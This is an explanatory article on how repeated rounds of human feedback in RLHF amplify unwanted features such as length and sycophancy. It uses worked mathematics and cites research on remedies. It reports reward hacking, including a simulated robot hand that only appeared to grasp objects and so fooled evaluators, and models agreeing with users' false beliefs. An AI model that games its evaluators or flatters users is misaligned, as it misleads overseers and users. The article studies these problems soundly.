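# Feedback Loops in Repeated Human Feedback on a Changing System

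## How repeated human feedback forms a loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training an AI system on people's opinions of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. In production, RLHF "is rarely a single pass", according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). People judge the system's answers, developers change the system to suit those judgements, and people then judge the changed system's answers, so their earlier choices affect what they see later. This loop can increase features of the answers that nobody asked for, such as extra words or agreement with the user's existing views.

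### One round

The system being trained is called the policy. For each prompt x, it assigns every possible output y a probability π(y | x). It answers by sampling one output from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce a curt answer once and a rambling one the next time. Each round starts with this sampling, and the outputs shown to people in that round are called its judged set.

People usually compare outputs instead of grading them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and pick the better clip. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but even comparisons are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon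 and colleagues tried their own task of picking the best of four short texts and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Human judgement is also far too slow to guide training directly. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons for their summarisation models, but training the policy required scores for two million outputs. So developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score, and use it in place of the human judges.

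The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise results into a ranking. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a judge picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. For this gap of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If judges pick A over B in 73 cases out of 100, a well-fitted model will score A about one point above B.

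Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. The score also doesn't show why A won. If A was more accurate and also longer, both qualities may have influenced the judges, and the score would combine their effects.

Next the developers train the policy to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this training. The measure of straying is the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part. The objective for each prompt is then to choose π so as to maximise

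E[r(x, y)] − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the new policy's outputs and λ is the selection strength, that is, how hard the round pushes towards high scores. A large λ makes straying cheap. The literature is untidy about notation: in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) the letter β is the penalty coefficient, so that λ = 1/β, while Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the selection strength itself.

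If the policy could take any shape at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into −(1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π = π*.

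The new policy reweights the reference policy. If one output scores one point higher than another, the new policy multiplies its odds against the other by exp(λ). For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, with the reference policy giving A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8. If A scores one point higher, its probability rises to about 0.40 at λ = 1 and about 0.65 at λ = 2. An output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its score.

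Real training only approximates this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty coefficient at 0.001, which makes λ equal to 1,000. With that value, the formula implies that a lead of a hundredth of a point multiplies the odds of an output by about 22,000. Training stopped long before the policy changed that much. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a point, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unnecessary. In a run like theirs, the effective selection strength probably depends more on the length of training than on the nominal λ. The formula still gives the right direction of change.

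Best-of-N selection has a similar effect by drawing N outputs for a prompt, scoring each with the reward model and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the selection stronger. Developers can also train the policy on the selected outputs, as Meta did for *Llama 2* (2023), where it called the method rejection sampling.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* rearranges the equation for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. This makes little difference to the loop, since judgements still shape the policy and the policy still produces the outputs.

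### From one round to many

The steps so far do not require a loop, since developers could collect one large set of comparisons, fit one reward model, train one policy and stop. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual terms: offline RLHF uses comparisons collected beforehand, and online RLHF collects more during training.

Suppose judges slightly prefer longer answers. In both the offline and online cases, this preference enters the reward model and may well make the policy wordier. In the offline case, the comparisons have already been collected using the original policy's answers, so the judges' choices can't change what they see. In the online case, the wordier policy writes the next set of answers, and people who earlier chose between two shortish answers now choose between two longish ones. They might keep favouring the longer one or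 get tired of long answers, but either way a feedback loop has formed because their earlier choices changed the answers they now compare.

Developers accept the extra cost of collecting feedback repeatedly mainly because a reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and training the policy produces such outputs. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017. Their normal set-up ran three processes side by side: the policy acted, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. When they instead collected every comparison at the start, the results were poor and sometimes bizarre. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring, and kept up endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with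 training.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models, refitting the reward model 19 times during a run. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with ongoing collection over the one trained on a fixed set 71% of the time. But the two did about equally well at continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. This suggests that a fixed set can be enough when the task is simple and needs little data.

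By 2022, Bai and colleagues were retraining their reward models and policies roughly every week on fresh comparisons from crowdworkers. They had found that their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring examples. A policy trained to score well would supply more of them. To check that the benefit did not come from having more data, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another on a mixture of the same total size, a third of it from models trained in the online rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. *Llama 2* describes the same weekly schedule at Meta, with five successive versions and over a million comparisons, and gives the same reason for it.

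*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, starting in January 2024, of the chatbots with invented personalities that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the team used conversations with the latest model, had annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, refitted the reward models and trained the next version. A reward model finished in September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on that month's batch of ready-made conversations, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the three batches from the next three months, where chance would be 50%. Some of that drop may come from changes in what users talked about or what annotators were asked, rather than from the changing policy, but it is still a reason to keep refitting the reward model.

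Running many rounds requires some decisions that a single round does not. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) groups them into three: whether to keep the comparisons from earlier rounds, whether to keep using the earlier reward models, and which policy to start the next round from. The choice of starting policy tends to determine the reference policy too. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy from the same early model each round. Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints as the reference policy, so the reference gradually follows the policy being trained. A fixed reference penalises the policy's total change across rounds, whereas one that developers reset each round penalises only the change in the latest round.

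The outputs people judge do not always come only from the newest policy. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF narrows the range of a policy's outputs, so they had crowdworkers judge outputs from several rounds' snapshots at the same time. The *Llama 2* team drew the two answers in each pair from two different model variants. Both practices weaken the loop somewhat, because people still judge older outputs, but neither eliminates it.

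### Three things that can drift

Here, "drift" means change that accumulates over rounds. Three parts of the loop can drift, so the term is of little use unless we specify which part.

The policy drifts when its distribution over outputs changes, and comparing its answers to a fixed list of prompts across rounds reveals the drift. If its answers to the same hundred questions average 150 words in the first round and 240 in the sixth, the policy has drifted toward longer answers.

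The reward model drifts when refitting changes how it scores the same outputs. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the test for drift is whether the difference between two old answers' scores has grown, shrunk or changed sign. Average reward can rise from one round to the next because the policy's outputs score better or because the reward model was fitted differently, so a rise alone does not show which one happened.

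The judges have drifted when they give the same pair of outputs a different verdict than before. People may have grown used to a style or tired of it, or the company may have hired different people or rewritten the instructions. Nie and colleagues say they kept their annotation guidelines largely constant, but the specific questions for annotators changed over the project in response to user feedback, new features and failures they wanted to fix. So "the judges" in the loop has to mean both the people and their instructions.

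A change in the policy, the judges or the reward model can cause a change in another. Even if no judge ever changes their mind about any pair, the reward model can drift, because a changed policy puts different pairs in front of the judges and the refitted model learns from those. To distinguish this from drift caused by judges changing their minds, a developer has to keep old outputs and send some of them back to the judges later, so that at least the outputs stay the same.

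### What makes a feature spurious

Feedback increases some features that developers hoped for, such as correct arithmetic. A feature is spurious if feedback increases it but informed judges, on reflection, would not think it makes the output better.

Length is the clearest example. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so length and quality go together in many comparisons, and a reward model can learn to favor length instead of quality. Before fitting their reward model, Nie and colleagues filter the pairs by how much the two replies differ in length and number of emoji, to keep the model from relying on such features.

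The other example is agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues measure how strongly an answer endorses the stance in the prompt, whether or not that stance is true. They count endorsement as a failure, which they call sycophancy, only on prompts where the stance is false. An answer should agree with a user who is right, just as a proof that needs twelve steps should include all twelve. Agreement and length are spurious only when they increase without something that justifies the increase.

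The definition assumes a standard beyond the judges' immediate choice. If a better output just meant the one people pick, whatever made people pick an output would be an improvement, and no feature could be spurious. An early case shows why few would accept that. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI responded by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. The further standard was clear in this case, since whether the hand held the object was a matter of fact.

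With text, it is often less clear whether a feature is spurious, and the right standard remains in dispute. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Their labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check for and a copied sentence is seldom inaccurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices trained it, since a good result shows only that the model fits those choices. The same caution applies to the crowdworkers' preference for the models that Bai and colleagues trained in rounds. Whether copying was a spurious feature depends on what a summary is for, which the 60,000 comparisons could not establish.

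## How one round of selection raises an unwanted feature

Reweighting outputs by exp(λr) affects spurious features the same way it affects good ones. Shapira and colleagues calculate how much one round of reweighting changes any measurable property of the outputs, then apply the result to sycophancy.

### The covariance condition

Let g(x, y) measure the property. It could be the number of words in an answer, or it could be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The new policy's average of g equals the reference policy's average of g × exp(λr), divided by Z, and Z is itself the reference policy's average of exp(λr). Subtracting the old average of g from the new one gives

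change in average g = (E[g × exp(λr)] − E[g] × E[exp(λr)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(λr)) / Z,

where every average on the right is over the reference policy's outputs for one prompt. The covariance, Cov, is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, the property increases exactly when it covaries with exp(λr) under the policy that training started from. The condition doesn't require the property to be the reason for the high scores.

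When selection is weak, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, so the change is roughly λ × Cov(g, r). For a given λ, the change then depends only on how the property and the score vary together.

Many features are simply present or absent. Call the share of reference outputs with the feature p, the average of exp(λr) among them m₁, and the average among the rest m₀. The formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

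which amounts to multiplying the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the outputs have the feature and zero when all or none do, because selection can only choose among outputs that differ. If a policy gives the same factual answer whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) is close to zero and even a reward model that favours agreement has little to work on.

Strong selection can have the opposite effect from weak selection, because exp(λr) gives great weight to the few highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.05, and at λ = 1 training still makes agreement slightly more common. At λ = 2 the rare excellent corrections dominate m₀, and the odds of agreement fall to about a thirtieth of what they were. Shapira and colleagues construct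 an example of this form. Likewise, a few agreeing answers with very high scores could make strong selection increase agreement.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, which describes the procedure exactly. Let U(y) be the fraction of reference outputs that score no higher than y. Ignoring tied scores, an output wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1), and it has N chances to be among the draws. So

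change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

If answers with some feature score at the 60th percentile on average, best-of-2 selection multiplies their share by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Best-of-N selection can't increase any output's probability more than N-fold.

### Direct reward and hitchhiking

An assistant might have a verbal tic, such as using the phrase "plot twist" in 2% of its answers. Nobody asked for it, and informed judges wouldn't mind if it disappeared.

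The phrase might spread through direct reward, where an answer with the phrase scores higher than the same answer without it. If the difference in score multiplied by λ is 0.3, then m₁/m₀ is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, and the phrase's share rises from 2% to 2.7% in one round.

Alternatively, the phrase might have no premium of its own while playfulness has a premium of 1.0. A tenth of the answers are playful, and the phrase appears in 11% of playful answers and 1% of plain ones, or again 2% overall. Training raises the playful share from 10% to about 23%, so the phrase's share rises to 0.23 × 11% + 0.77 × 1%, or 3.3%. This is hitchhiking, and here it raises the phrase's share more than the direct premium did. It happens because 55% of the answers with the phrase are playful, compared with 9% of the rest. The phrase's share rises as much as it would with a direct premium of about 0.52.

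A developer could tell hitchhiking from a direct premium by looking at playful and plain answers separately. Hitchhiking leaves the phrase's rate at 11% in playful answers and 1% in plain ones, whereas a direct premium raises these rates to about 14% and 1.3%. Even if selection made every answer playful, hitchhiking could raise the phrase's overall rate only to 11%, a limit that doesn't apply to a direct premium.

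The ceiling depends on the reward model scoring playfulness and ignoring the phrase, but a model that learns from comparisons may fail to separate the two. In the extreme case, the reward model can detect the phrase but not playfulness. The judges care only about playfulness, and they pick a playful answer over a plain one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, they will pick that answer about 61% of the time, because it is more often the playful one. The best-fitting score for the phrase is then about 0.43. At λ = 1, the phrase's share rises to 3.0%, a little less than through hitchhiking, but the phrase now becomes more common in plain answers too, and the ceiling no longer applies.

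Real reward models presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a feature to gain weight when it plays no part in the judges' preferences. It may predict the winner by itself, or it may gain some predictive power by correlating with a quality that does. More comparisons from the same source don't help, because they contain the same correlation. In the "plot twist" example, better detection of playfulness would help, because the phrase would add nothing to the predictions of a reward model that measured playfulness perfectly.

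### From judgements to a premium

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly and data are unlimited, the score gap between two answers equals the log-odds that judges pick the first, that is, the logarithm of the odds. Averaging this over all mixed pairs gives

average score with the feature − average score without it = mean log-odds in mixed pairs.

When selection is weak, the sign of this mean determines whether the feature becomes more common. This mean is the tilt that Shapira and colleagues look for in judges' choices. It excludes comparisons between two agreeing answers or between two correcting ones.

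The mean log-odds can be negative even when judges prefer the feature in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten answers containing "plot twist" use it lightly, and judges pick them over an answer without it 60% of the time. In the tenth, the phrase ruins the answer, and judges pick it 1% of the time. Answers with the phrase win 54% of mixed pairs. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of only +0.41, while a 1% win rate is −4.60, so the mean is about −0.09 and the reward model scores the phrase slightly below its absence. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority is.

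That result applies to weak selection, but in this example stronger selection reverses it. At λ = 1, selecting on the same scores almost eliminates the ruined answers, which were already rare, and promotes the light ones. The odds of the phrase therefore rise by 35%, which a developer who checked only the mean would miss.

Real judgements may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the learned gap can differ from the mean log-odds. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four possible answers in which the mean is +0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07. They also show that if every mixed-pair probability, actual or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are off by ε on average, the gap is at least the mean log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the reward model is guaranteed to favour the feature if the mean is above 0.22, which is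 equivalent to a preference of about 56%.

Judges might favour agreement because a supportive answer can seem kinder, even to someone who doesn't share the user's belief. Judges who do share the belief may also think that the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and that independent judges would reduce the effect, but they don't test this. Including both sides of an issue in the prompts would not remove the preference for agreement, because the same judges can favour opposite answers when users express opposite beliefs.

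### What reward models have picked up

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, favour answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions with a false belief attached. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first.

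The reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, but on roughly 30–40% they scored the agreeing answers higher, which would push a policy towards repeating the user's mistake. The rates were similar across the three models, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem, at least within this range.

They then sampled answers from a different model and used best-of-N selection. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts with a positive tilt and less common on the others. This is roughly what the theorem predicts when the same reward model both measures the tilt and selects the answers. The useful finding is that a tilt measured on answers written to specification carried over to another model's ordinary answers. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, but that comparison involves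 only one pair of models.

The agreeing and correcting answers may have differed in more than agreement. An instruction to support the user probably also produces a warmer tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The experiment therefore can't establish whether agreement or an encouraging style produced the premium. They also did not measure human choices in mixed pairs, so only the theory supports the claim that biased judges lead to biased scores, and it assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

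Tone seems to affect scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts for 19 features and estimated how many points each feature added, holding the others constant. Harmlessness, one of the two intended features, added 2.09 points. Eloquence, which they count as unintended, added 0.81, and positive sentiment also raised the score. At λ = 1, an extra 0.81 points would more than double the odds of an eloquent answer. But eloquence had added 1.40 points in an earlier version of the model, trained only on other data, so further training on human comparisons can also reduce an unintended feature's effect on the score.

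In 26% of the pairs, the later model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Spurious features may not explain all of these disagreements, because many of the human choices may have been close to guesses. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither answer in 73% of the pairs, and when Revel and colleagues read the pairs, they often could not tell the two answers apart.

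A regression on existing answers can attribute to one feature the effect of another that often occurs with it, so rewriting the answers is a more direct test. Revel and colleagues had a small language model change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while preserving the meaning, and the share of pairs on which the reward model matched the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other answer rose by 13%.

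*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a cruder intervention, which adds stock phrases to answers without changing their content. In one example, a reward model preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July 1776 as the date on which the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The researchers added a warning to the August answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a line to the July answer calling it helpful and safe. The model then preferred the July answer. Since the dates hadn't changed, the added words themselves must have raised or lowered the scores, which is direct reward. The researchers were searching for such reversals, so the example doesn't show how common they are.

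### Penalising the feature or correcting the comparisons

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty c from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by exp(−λc). Agreement stays at its original rate if m₁ × exp(−λc) = m₀, which gives

c = (1/λ) × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is already no larger than m₀. They prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement on the prompt, the one this penalty produces is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training.

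The same penalty would work on the verbal tic, whether raters favored the phrase itself or it spread by hitchhiking on playful answers. In the hitchhiking example, a λc of 0.52 would keep the phrase at 2%, and playful answers would still rise to 22.5%, compared with 23.2% without the penalty. So in principle a developer can keep the unwanted feature from rising with little loss of the wanted one.

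Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation in practice, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This prevents an increase on average, but agreement may still increase on some prompts. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, which could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the policy's internal activations. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply their views without stating them, and an answer can endorse a view by choosing which facts to mention. Training against a faulty detector would also favour outputs that exploit its faults.

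They did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. That result supports the general approach, but no one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The penalty also does not reduce sycophancy that the starting policy already has.

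Moya and colleagues intervene earlier, by adding ties to the comparisons. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature. To remove credit from "plot twist", a developer would copy an answer containing the phrase, delete the phrase from the copy, and flip a coin to decide which version counts as the winner. Each version wins half the time, so the phrase can't help predict the winner of these pairs, and giving it weight makes the predictions worse.

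Some ties have more effect than others, and a tie whose two versions already get equal scores has none. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary comparisons first, rank the candidate ties by the score gap between the two versions, and keep those with the largest gaps. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, so the scores came from the policy itself.

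One test used real answers in which the safe one always won. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, usually giving the safe one more, and then tested the model on pairs in which the safe answer usually had fewer. The model favoured the safe answer 68.4% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 59.3% with 500 random ties. In an invented hotel-recommendation task, details such as lobby size correlated with quality during training, and the correlation was reversed in the test. The corresponding figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. Beating the result of 750 random ties took 300 selected ties for hotels and 500 for emojis.

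In a simpler simulated model, adding the full pool of 500 ties slightly lowered accuracy on pairs like the training data, from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the spurious features did help predict the winner there. On pairs without the misleading correlation, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 81.1%.

Ties don't stop hitchhiking, because a reward model that learns to ignore "plot twist" can still favour playfulness. In the example, the policy would then produce more playful answers, and the phrase would still reach 3.3%. The ties would restore the 11% ceiling, while the penalty would hold the phrase at 2%.

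Both remedies require the developer to know which feature to look for. Ties also require an edit that changes the feature without changing the answer's quality. Moya and colleagues used features they could edit exactly, and they leave open how to make reliable ties from natural preference data and how many to use. Making a tie by deleting a catchphrase is easy, but making one for sycophancy is harder, because removing an endorsement of a false belief usually improves the answer, so the pair is no longer a tie.

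## How small effects compound over rounds

In the direct-reward example, one round of training raised the share of answers containing "plot twist" from 2% to 2.7%, a change that few users would notice. Over more rounds, the share may stay at 2.7% or rise to nearly 100%, depending largely on which reference policy the developers use.

### Multiplying the rounds together

Call the first policy π₀, and let r₁, …, r_T be the scores from the reward models of rounds 1 to T. Suppose the developers reset the reference to the latest policy at the start of every round. Round 1 multiplies each output's probability by exp(λr₁), round 2 multiplies the result by exp(λr₂), and so on, with a new constant each time to keep the total at one. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the policy after T rounds is

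π_T(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(λ × [r₁(x, y) + … + r_T(x, y)]) / Z(x).

If the scores are the same in every round, the exponent is λTr, and T rounds have the same effect as one round with T times the selection strength. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the same result for rewards that a program can check, showing that T rounds are equivalent to one round with the penalty coefficient divided by T.

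If the developers instead keep π₀ as the reference throughout, the result is

π_T(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(λ r_T(x, y)) / Z(x).

Only the latest reward model appears here. Earlier rounds can still have an indirect effect, because the judges compared outputs from earlier policies.

The table tracks the phrase "plot twist" over 20 rounds with resets. In the direct case, the phrase's premium times λ is 0.3 in every round. In the hitchhiking case, playfulness has a premium of 1.0 and the phrase has none.

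| Rounds | Direct premium | Hitchhiking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 29% | 11.0% |
| 20 | 89% | 11.0% |

With a fixed reference and the same scores, the shares would still be 2.7% and 3.3% after 20 rounds.

The direct premium multiplies the odds by 1.35 every round, but the share rises slowly at first and then quickly. It gains 0.7 percentage points in the first round and more than 7 in the thirteenth, when it passes half, because the gain depends on p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Extrapolating from the first few rounds would therefore badly underestimate the later gains. Hitchhiking raises the share faster at first, but by round 5 about 94% of answers are playful, and the phrase is close to its 11% ceiling.

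That ceiling disappears if the reward model can detect the phrase but not playfulness. Training on the phrase alone doesn't change the share of playful answers among those with the phrase or among those without it. Judges therefore keep favouring the phrase when only one of the two answers contains it, and each new reward model again gives it a score of about 0.43. After ten rounds with resets, 60% of answers contain the phrase, but only 37% are playful.

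Over many rounds, even a very rare output can become common. At 0.3 per round, a phrase that starts in one answer per million reaches 1% after 31 rounds. This requires the reward model to favour a phrase it has probably never seen, perhaps because it resembles others that judges liked. A developer who read the whole first judged set would almost certainly not find the phrase. Repeated rounds can also bring out good answers that the first policy rarely produced.

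### Resetting the reference in practice

Some developers choose a middle option between a fixed and a reset reference. Suppose each round moves the reference a tenth of the way towards the latest policy, measured in log-probabilities. With a premium of 0.3, "plot twist" would then appear in 3.5% of answers after ten rounds and 4.6% after 20. The compounding is ten times slower but has no ceiling. Nie and colleagues average checkpoints to make their reference, which matches this arithmetic only roughly.

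A fixed reference also has little effect if the penalty is as weak as the one Bai and colleagues used. If a developer then started each round from the latest policy, changes would accumulate much as they do with resets. Bai and colleagues avoided this by restarting from the same early model each round. Wolf and colleagues have since tested how much such restarts matter.

When the reward is right, developers want small effects to accumulate. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes training language models to solve maths problems using a Python interpreter. The researchers paired right and wrong solutions by checking the final answers, then trained the models on these pairs over three rounds. One seven-billion-parameter model initially scored 77.5% on a set of school problems and 46.1% on a harder set. Its scores rose to 79.9% and 48.0% with a fixed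 reference model, and to 83.9% and 51.2% when the reference model was reset each round. The researchers warn that moving further from the initial model can harm performance on other kinds of task.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resetting the reference policy at intervals within a single run, without refitting the reward model. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and a larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results. A one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference policy. Resets also improved two of the three other policies by about 8 and 16 points, and barely changed the third.

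According to the formula, weakening the penalty should have produced the same gain. The researchers tried a range of penalties on the one-billion-parameter policy, and none matched the resets. Their explanation is that training for long enough between resets leads the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the score, and where the reward model is more accurate. On a different task, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets did about as well as a fixed reference for two policies and slightly worse for a third. So the formula is a reasonable guide to what accumulates, but it can't predict how well a real run will do. Neither experiment tracked a spurious feature across the resets.

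### Errors that cancel and errors that build up

Resets add up the reward models' mistakes along with everything they get right. For any two answers, the difference between their scores in round t can be divided into three parts,

w + s + n_t,

where w is the difference that informed judges would endorse, s is an error that recurs in every round, and n_t is an error that arises afresh each time, independently of the other rounds. After T rounds the total is

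Tw + Ts + (n₁ + … + n_T).

Independent errors partly cancel over repeated rounds. Their variances add, so if each has standard deviation σ, their sum after T rounds has standard deviation σ√T, while the wanted part grows in proportion to T. Suppose w is 0.1 in favour of the more accurate answer, σ is 0.2, the errors are normally distributed and there is no shared error. After one round, there is a 31% chance that training has favoured the less accurate answer. After 25 rounds, the wanted part totals 2.5, the summed errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the chance is 0.6%. The shared error s also grows in proportion to T, so repetition doesn't reduce it relative to w.

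Much of the independent error comes from small samples. If judges make 10,000 comparisons per round and 2% of answers contain "plot twist", about 390 pairs will have the phrase in only one answer, and chance alone gives the phrase's estimated score a standard deviation of about 0.1. At λ = 1, twenty such errors typically add up to 0.45 in either direction, so the phrase would end up in 1.3% to 3.1% of answers about two times in three. A shared error of 0.1 per round adds up to 2 over 20 rounds and puts the phrase in 13% of answers. After 50 rounds, the shared error would put it in 75% of answers, while independent errors would usually leave it in 1% to 4%.

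This averaging also preserves biases that are too small to notice. If the judges' taste for the phrase is worth only 0.05, they pick the answer containing it in 51.25% of otherwise equal pairs. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 12,500 pairs in which only one answer has the phrase to distinguish this from a coin flip, or about 320,000 comparisons in all. A reward model fitted to 10,000 comparisons could easily get the sign wrong. Over 50 rounds, the sampling errors largely cancel while the 0.05 preference accumulates, so on average the phrase would end up in about 20% of answers.

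Errors are likely to recur for several reasons. Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines largely constant across versions, so anything the guidelines omitted probably stayed unmentioned. Workers hired from the same pool each round have similar tastes. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model may fail to detect the same qualities, such as the playfulness in the example, and a fixed set of prompts keeps producing the same coincidences between features. The errors don't have to be identical to accumulate. If the errors of any two rounds have a correlation of only 0.1, that correlation accounts for more than half of the variance in the total after 12 rounds.

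Keeping old comparisons lets noise in the first batch affect every later reward model. With equal batches and 20 rounds, however, this pooling raises the typical accumulated error only from about 4.5σ to 6.0σ, and the error still grows in proportion to √T.

A shared source of error would also explain why the three reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement at similar rates, though the models may have failed on different prompts.

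*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a shared error built in. The researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 using a rule that favoured images an automatic classifier could label confidently. They then retrained the generator on those. The rule didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more uneven over the rounds. Because one classifier made all the choices, the experiment can't show how often human judges repeat their errors, but it does show that a weak side effect of the selection rule built up.

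### Retraining on the outputs people pick

That experiment was part of a wider study of what happens when AI systems learn from outputs that people have already chosen. Users of the image generator Midjourney, for example, get four pictures for each prompt and can ask for a larger version of one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, so a developer can use it to train a model on users' choices without a reward model or rejected outputs.

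In the model that Ferbach and colleagues analyse, a user sees M outputs from the current policy and picks output x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The next policy learns to reproduce the picks. When M is very large, they show that

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)],

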